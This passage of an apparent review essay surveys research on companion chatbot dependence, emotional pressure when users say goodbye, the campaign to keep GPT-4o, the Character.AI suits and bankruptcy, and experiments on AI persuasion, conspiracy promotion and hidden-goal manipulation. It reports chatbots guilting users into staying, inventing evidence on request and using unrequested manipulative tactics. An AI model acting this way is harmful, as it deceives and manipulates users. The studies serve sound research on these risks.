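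Across the whole group, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes. The effect of topic is also unclear. Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations led to slightly less dependence than a free choice of topic, whereas people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues relied on the chatbot more when discussing personal matters than politics.

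In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company than the word-game group after one week and after two, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

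Four weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 40 had kept playing the word games (62%) and 14 had kept using Replika (22%). By then, 26 were still playing the games and six were still chatting with Replika.

This is good evidence that companion chatbots do not make everyone who tries them dependent. It is weaker evidence about people who seek one out, since the researchers chose the app and paid participants to use it. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest effect on loneliness. A strong habit also doesn't establish dependence, because it need not harm someone's relationships. The 26 people still doing their daily puzzle had a stronger habit than most of the Replika users, but probably few of them lost friends because of it.

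### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Companies that sell subscriptions or advertising have a reason to keep users talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, 12% to 23% contained a farewell, as did more than 50% of the longest conversations. The most involved users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving.

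For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six companion apps. After four exchanges, it sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then read the replies and marked those that used emotional pressure. These made up 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app from a public benefit corporation, produced none. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

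The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, implied that the chatbot would suffer, or demanded an answer. In some, the character physically stopped the user from leaving. The category is broad, since a human host may say "You're leaving already?" just to be polite. The audit also doesn't show whether anyone at these companies wanted these replies, because a model could learn them from fiction or ordinary human goodbyes. The result for Flourish suggests that developers can avoid such replies.

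The researchers then tried some of these replies on 1,161 American adults who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot. On average, people who got a plain goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who read a plea that the chatbot existed only for them stayed for 42 seconds. Questionnaires suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment or guilt. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it, including one who told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

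Staying an extra minute and a half is far from dependence, and in a further experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. But if the tactic is manipulation, the process harm described earlier occurs even when the user leaves at once. De Freitas has since suggested that a chatbot that seems distressed exploits the user's wish to look after it, so leaving means abandoning someone in need as well as giving up a comfort. The lack of guilt in the experiment is only weak evidence against this, because participants had known the chatbot for just 15 minutes. De Freitas expects the effect to be stronger in users who are already attached.

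### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the older model for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again before the retirement, partly because they found the newer model cold.

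Some of the protesters were grieving. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 posts from the first nine days. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for a chance to say goodbye. A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning.

Others had more practical complaints. A creative professional told OpenAI that losing the model without notice was "a huge blow to business". Users said that GPT-5 was less creative or contradicted itself, and customers objected to losing a choice they had paid for. In Lai's collection, about 27% of posts expressed attachment and 13% described relying on the model for work, and some did both.

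*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, using a language model to sort 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the relationship. About 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count in two categories.

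*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement that the new model was worse. These figures don't support such a simple reading, since most posts that gave a reason did not mention the relationship. They also don't show how many users were attached, because the posts came from only 381 accounts in Lai's study and 6,270 in Wu's. According to De Freitas, ChatGPT users typically feel less close to it than to anyone in their lives, while Replika users feel closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

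In its retirement notice for GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some users needed time to adapt their work and preferred its warmth. It was now retiring GPT-4o because newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Wu notes that the company had also listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Something similar happened in August 2025, when users' objections, some of which came from attachment, led OpenAI to reverse its decision to withdraw GPT-4o. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o aimed for this outcome, so it is not a clear case of misaligned influence. Users who are attached to a model may also be right that its replacement does their work badly.

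### The deaths and the suits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created, and many of its users have been children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Setzer had suffered a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the characters. Several lawsuits accused the company of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, and it settled them in early 2026.

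The case was settled without a verdict, so the claim that a chatbot caused the teenager's death remains an allegation. A trial would have had to separate the chatbot's role from everything else in his troubled life, including whatever drew him so strongly to the character. Harrison Dupré's account makes it plausible that the teenager's attachment mattered, but one case cannot show how much.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won an auction for its app, brand and AI models. The buyer, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The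 News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A court still has to hold a hearing on the sale. Character.AI says the service will continue and that it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

About 40 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' conversations. They say the data cover more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. People tell companion chatbots a great deal, perhaps partly because the chatbots invite it. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the attorneys general's account of a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

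### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots also do some good. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, some of them his own, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. People said they felt heard. Over a week of daily use, each session brought relief, but the effect did not grow. In a six-week study, students who used a wellbeing companion did better than students without one. In a survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped stop them from taking their own lives. In another experiment, however, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot.

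Talking to a chatbot can make someone feel better for an evening without changing how they feel after a month. Kirk and colleagues also found that people's moods improved after talking to a warm chatbot, but the improvement shrank over the weeks. However, their wellbeing result compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so having a chatbot could still be better than having none.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) reports a survey of 467 people who used chatbots socially. The people closest to their AI companions were much more likely to feel that the relationship met their need for care and belonging, but their general loneliness differed little from other users'. The survey can't show cause and effect, and lonely people may seek out closer companionship in the first place.

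In most of these experiments, ordinary people chatted for a few minutes a day. But the worst fears and the best hopes concern isolated people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours because they have nobody else to talk to. The evidence on them comes mostly from surveys and anecdotes.

### Who may call an attachment harmful

Suppose the widower's daughter wants him to delete the app, and he tells her that talking to the chatbot is the best part of his day. He has a strong case. Sahandi and Banks draw on a view that treats such bonds as valid experiences rather than errors, and in their survey people could feel deep companionship without believing that the chatbot had a mind. If he is not deceived, his daughter's distaste is no better a reason for him to delete the app than it would be for him to stop rereading his late wife's letters.

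A user knows better than anyone what he values, but he is less able to judge how the app affects his life, because he can't see how the year would have gone without it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed politics ended up slightly better off than people who discussed their feelings, but participants could not have known this from their own experience. A user's habits are also poor evidence, because wanting something is different from liking it, and he may open the app every night long after he has stopped enjoying it much.

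His daughter can point out that he hasn't been to choir since March and sleeps badly, but he should judge how much that matters, preferably after a few days away from the app. If he wishes he were still going to choir, or has tried to cut down and failed, the attachment is harming him by his own standards, and others can say so without overruling him.

The case is harder if he no longer cares about the choir. People's interests change as they age and grieve, but months of easy company may also have changed what he wants. His daughter isn't neutral either, since she may just wish he rang her more often. The company has the fullest record of his evenings but earns money from them. For an adult who can look after himself, the best others can do is probably to show him what has changed and leave the decision to him.

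A 14-year-old has a weaker claim than an adult to decide alone whether to form an attachment to a chatbot. Adults limit what children may do even when the children enjoy it, and a child has less experience of friendship to compare a chatbot with. But parents can't judge an attachment they don't know about, and these conversations usually happen in private.

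## Persuasion towards a goal set by someone else

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its user. If the man at his desk had decided that his colleagues were harmless, it would probably have agreed with that too. In persuasion, someone else, such as a political campaign, a charity, a fraudster or a research team, chooses a view in advance, and the chatbot tries to bring the reader to it, whatever the reader thought before. The goal is usually in the chatbot's standing instructions, which the reader never sees.

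Persuasion should be easier to resist than flattery, because people doubt what seems wrong to them, and a chatbot that argues against their opinions gives them many reasons to doubt it. Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments that show how much this doubt helps people resist.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Persuasion* is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, by fair or unfair means. Suppose a charity is raising money for a children's hospital. If it tells a donor honestly what last year's gifts paid for, it is using *rational persuasion*, because it gives her relevant evidence and lets her judge it. If it tells her that any decent person would have given by now, it is using guilt rather than evidence. This is *manipulation*, persuasion that works by getting around or weakening a person's ability to reason. If the charity invents a dying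 child, it is using *deception*, which Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat as a special case of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

These terms describe a process of influence, regardless of its outcome. A doctor might frighten a smoker into quitting, a harmful process with a good outcome, and an adviser might argue honestly for an investment that then fails. Laws can depend on the outcome as well as the process. The European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measure both process and outcome, partly because a developer can observe a model's methods before release but can't yet observe their effects on users.

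Both definitions refer to what a persuader does deliberately, so they are hard to apply to a language model. In practice, researchers count manipulative remarks and measure how much people's beliefs change.

### What made chatbots more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on about 77,000 British adults, run with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Each participant rated a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. Across 19 models and 707 issues, the average model version moved people 9.4 points towards its assigned side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

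The researchers varied several things at once to find out what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o that differed only in its later training | 3.5 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
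| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the reader | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would shift the reader's opinion, then used its predictions to choose among the replies. This resembles training on approval, except that replies are scored on how much they change minds instead of how much people like them. The method raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a big company's product or being limited by its safeguards.

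No method of tailoring arguments to the reader made them as much as one point more persuasive, though many people had expected personal information to be the most dangerous factor. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas in the British experiments conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

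The researchers also gave the models eight persuasion strategies. Appealing to the reader's moral values and deep canvassing, in which campaigners encourage people to talk about their own experiences, both worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best. Conversations with more checkable claims shifted people's opinions more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions.

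Accuracy fell as persuasion increased. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate by the study's measure. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbot moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start. It made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, so a reader saw six or seven inaccurate claims. In an average conversation, it made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, so a reader saw about one.

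The false claims do not seem to be why the chatbots were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, offered the explanation that chatbots make false claims because, when they need a great many facts, they "run out of good ones" and use worse ones.

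A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

### Against champion debaters

A language model can produce facts much faster than anyone can type, so it might beat even expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, readers rated one of ten British policy positions, then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with either a person or an AI model, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

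The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, voted on which positions everyone would argue for and did about eight hours of paid research. They could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

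| Human persuaders | Shift in readers' views | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI's result in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average over three experiments. The coaching was eight hours with a tool that let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the reader, and see what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance. The best of 275 people scored 9.9 points, and the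 AI scored about 13.9.

The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. So the researchers made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7.

Slowing the AI down cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Readers' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat or felt understood. This supports the idea that the AI's advantage came from how much information it gave.

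The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. At the rate found in the earlier experiments, 25 extra claims would add about 7.5 points, but the fast AI beat the slow one by only 4.2, so later claims probably add less. The coached debaters also tied with the slow AI, even though they made only four or five checkable claims per conversation and it made 12. Each of their claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have also persuaded people in some other way.

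In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each reader a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased donations by 6.6p per reader and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3p, more than three times the canvassers' increase. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

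The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered five to ten months after a political conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

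### Voters in three elections

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues during three election campaigns. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. When the chatbots discussed policy, the pro-Harris one moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

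The chatbots were mostly polite and offered evidence, and they became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the ones supporting left-leaning candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that this happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay factual. They also report that conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about a candidate's personality, and that about a third of the effect in the American experiment remained after a month.

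Moving someone a few points on a scale seldom changes a vote. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the chatbot makes people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said about one in 25 participants in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported a change in voting intention.

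### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Psychologists have often argued that people believe conspiracy theories because doing so meets needs such as certainty or control, which would make believers hard to persuade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to persuade them had failed because the counterarguments were too general. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes.

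Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. Many participants with entrenched beliefs also changed their minds. A professional fact-checker checked a set of the AI's claims and rated 99.2% true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected the number of people in their main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, which left the estimated drop in belief at about 20%.

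Most people would approve of using a chatbot to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could also increase it. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards promoted the theories just as readily, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9 when it argued against them.

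One participant was 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, and confidence fell to 10%. Such corrections usually reduced belief to below its starting level. However, participants received them immediately and after learning that the chatbot had misled them, which is not how people would normally encounter a correction.

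Very large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the chatbot argued for the theory. In another experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory made people much less willing to share posts that supported it. Arguments for a theory had little effect on what they would share, so people can apparently come to believe something and still hesitate to say it in public.

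Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the amount by which it raised belief in conspiracy theories to 4.6 points, but barely reduced its ability to lower belief. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory, it didn't try, and often argued the opposite. In the rest, it kept nearly two thirds of its usual effect even though few of its claims were false. It could still mention suspicious facts and leave out the context that explained them, which psychologists call paltering. The factual chatbot in the simulation of delusional spirals worked in the same way, but this experiment involved real people.

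Models differed greatly in whether they would lie on request. The researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the theory in at least 88% of conversations, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% and mostly argued against it. On average, people who talked to GPT-5.2 when it had been told to promote a theory believed that theory less afterwards.

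### When the instructions were to manipulate

The chatbots in these experiments mostly used facts to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look directly for manipulation in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy. Others divided an imaginary sum of money between a safe investment fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

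The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards the risky fund. For one group of participants, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. For another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make up information. A third group read a set of one-sided cards instead of talking to the model. Afterwards, participants could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or putting some of their bonus into the investment, although the organisations and funds were fictitious.

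Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they gave only a goal. The researchers didn't count tactics in the conversations about money or health, so the rates there are unknown.

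The 8.8% figure is worrying because a model given a goal sometimes used manipulative tactics that nobody had asked for, even when it was told not to deceive. But a reply counted as manipulative if it contained a single appeal to fear, so the figure may include fair warnings about the consequences of a policy.

More manipulation did not reliably change more minds. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot outperformed the cards but did not differ significantly from each other. The chatbot did best on investments. There, explicit instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences more often, but did not significantly increase reversals or the share of people who invested their own bonus money. People exposed to appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to adopt the chatbot's position, while those exposed to attacks on another group were more likely to. These associations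 were weak and exploratory, and a model may have used guilt because a reader was already resisting.

The results were weak in the health task. The chatbot given only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's preferences, though the one with manipulative instructions reversed more of them. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safeguards made it cautious. The cards, written as reviews by other users in this task, were also unusually effective, so they were harder for the chatbots to outperform.

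The study measured how many people changed their minds or acted, whether through manipulation or legitimate means. It therefore shows that Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate and could persuade, but not that manipulation explained the persuasion. The study also could not ethically cause serious harm. Results from Indian participants differed from those of British and American participants on most measures, so findings from the other experiments described here, nearly all conducted in Western countries, may not hold elsewhere.

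### Whether many facts inform readers or overload them

It is partly reassuring that facts worked better than psychological techniques, because rational persuasion consists of giving people relevant evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that such conversations also worked when people thought the AI was human, so people were not simply deferring to a machine. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeeded despite people seeing them as AI. Wariness of the source still matters, though, since a model persuades less when people think it is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

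But the readers who faced the champion debaters' AI rival had little chance to check what it told them. It made about 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or roughly one every 23 seconds, including the time the reader spent typing. Readers were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Across the groups in that study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

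Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims persuade more, but their data can't show which are correct. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader, such as a tax's effect on small shops for a shop owner. Or readers may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. Only this shortcut would bypass a person's reasoning. A reader who weighs each claim properly is reasoning well, though from claims that somebody else selected.

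How long the effects lasted offers a little evidence on this. Attitudes that people form without much thought tend to fade faster. The human persuaders' messages were shorter and slower, which left more time for thought, but the AI's effect faded no faster than theirs. After several months, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. Both remaining effects were so small that the comparison is uncertain. The belief changes in the 2024 conspiracy experiments faded much less, possibly because the arguments were true and answered each believer's own evidence.

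Presenting many facts seems to overload readers' ability to check them rather than bypass their reasoning. Readers appear to think about the claims, but they mostly have to assume that they are true and that nothing important is missing. When a chatbot is honest and shows both sides, that assumption does readers no harm, and they may come away better informed. When somebody has chosen the conclusion in advance, readers can reason well and still be led to it. If that person also sets a pace that prevents readers from checking, the method counts as manipulation even if every claim is true.

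The nurse had only one number to look up. A reader given 37 claims about immigration would need an afternoon to check them, and would also have to identify what the chatbot had left out.

### Paid attention, fading effects and rival persuaders

Participants in these experiments were paid, and most people would not choose to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. Waldron reports that Rand himself calls getting people to engage a high bar. Two findings suggest that people did not engage only for the money. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could have left after two turns with their full fee, but on average stayed seven. The 2024 conspiracy experiments also worked on a separate group of survey-takers known for being inattentive. Still, all these people had signed up for a study, and someone with no interest in politics can close the window.

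People could instead encounter persuasion in conversations they started for another reason. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, gave Science News the example of a chatbot that, when asked about dinner, mentions that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. The experiments provide little evidence about this kind of persuasion. Such a remark lacks the dense argument that moved people, but it also comes without warning, whereas participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

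Another objection is that the effects were modest. Suppose that one in 25 voters who talk to a campaign's chatbot switch from the rival candidate to the campaign's. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the campaign would have to reach 12.5% of the electorate to improve its margin by one percentage point (0.125 × 0.04 × 2 = 0.01). In a large country that would take millions of long conversations, and some of the effect would wear off before polling day. A point could decide a close race, but a campaign might find it easier to reach voters in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe people's limited attention as a critical bottleneck for persuasion by AI.

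However, the effect of one conversation may be a poor guide to the effect of many. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day could hear a slanted case again before the effect of the last one had faded. Suppose each conversation moves a person 10 points and a third of the accumulated shift remains at the next one, a month later. The shift just after each conversation would be 10 points, then 13.3, then 14.4, levelling off at 15 (10 ÷ (1 − 1/3)). These numbers are illustrative, since none of the experiments tested repeated persuasion on the same issue in this way, and people might grow tired or suspicious of the argument.

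Rivals' efforts to persuade people may partly cancel out. Vargiu and Nai point out that real voters see many competing messages. If both parties in an election have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, neither gains much advantage. AI may also replace worse forms of persuasion, since much ordinary political advertising is selective or misleading.

This objection is strongest for public campaigns, where opponents can see each other's claims and answer them. It depends on rivals having similar access to the best systems, which the companies that build them could limit by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The objection is weaker for private conversations. If a chatbot gives a voter a misleading account of a candidate's tax plan, the candidate's campaign doesn't know about the conversation, and the voter may have no reason to look for a reply.

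## What protects a reader who is being influenced

When a chatbot gives a voter a misleading account of a tax plan in a private chat, nobody else is there to contradict it. The easiest way to help her is to warn her about the chatbot, for example that it tends to flatter or that somebody has told it what to argue. She still makes her own decision, but the warning helps only if it changes how she responds.

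### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether such a notice makes a chatbot less persuasive (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They asked 1,500 British adults to discuss a policy with a chatbot that had been instructed to argue for it using facts and to conceal that aim. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions.

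Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had talked to one, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The label's failure fits the earlier finding by Cheng and colleagues that flattery worked about as well whether people thought a person or an AI had written it.

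Participants who saw the instructions stayed engaged. They wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice, argued back more in their minds and judged the campaign's methods less acceptable. But half the effect remained, and people may stop paying attention to such a notice once they have seen it many times. The notice's protection also depends on the campaign publishing its real instructions.

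Warnings about flattery have worked less well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI. Others were also warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the strongest warning added that this had been shown to harm relationships and wellbeing.

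The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. With the two stronger banners, people trusted the chatbot a little less, found it less objective and were less inclined to use it again, by between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation. But they felt just as understood by it, were about as sure that they had been in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, since the strongest banner could have reduced people's belief that they were in the right by up to a fifth of a standard deviation.

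The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but there is a plausible reason the campaign's instructions helped more than the warning about flattery. A reader who knows that a campaign wants her to support a policy knows which way to correct for its influence. A reader who learns that a chatbot may agree with her even when she is wrong still has to work out whether she is wrong, which is what she wanted the chatbot's help with. The informed user in the simulation of delusional spirals could calculate how much to discount each reply, but real people can't. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people often accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

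Publishing a chatbot's instructions also helps only if someone wrote an instruction that calls for the harmful behavior. A chatbot that flatters people because of how it was trained may have no such instruction.

### Reminders and the laws behind them

WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, reports that states such as New York and California are asking companies to remind users that chatbots are not real. These reminders are based on the idea that people grow attached to a chatbot because they forget what it is. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study media and health, dispute this idea. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, so it won't judge or tease them. Reminding these people that it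 isn't human gives them no reason to confide less.

A reminder could also hurt. The widower knows he is typing good night to a program, and being reminded every evening might only make him feel more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about people who are already isolated, but accept that a carefully worded, well-timed reminder could be useful in some contexts. They argue this without testing it in a trial, so the harm from reminders is as unproven as the benefit.

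There is even less evidence for reminders to take a break. Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether they shorten conversations or reduce dependence. They might help someone who has lost track of time, especially on an app that pressures users to stay when they say goodbye. But users can dismiss the reminders, and those most at risk are probably the ones who most want to keep talking.

A law requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI may still be justified, because people are entitled to know what they are talking to, but it shouldn't count as protection against influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to name its sponsor and, if it uses personal data to target people, to explain how. Those rules do not cover chatbots. Extending them would at least require companies to disclose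 the kind of information that made a difference in the experiment.

### An interface that points out manipulation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM that comments on each chatbot reply as it arrives, rather than relying on one notice before the chat to cover everything. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. About half of them used DISARM.

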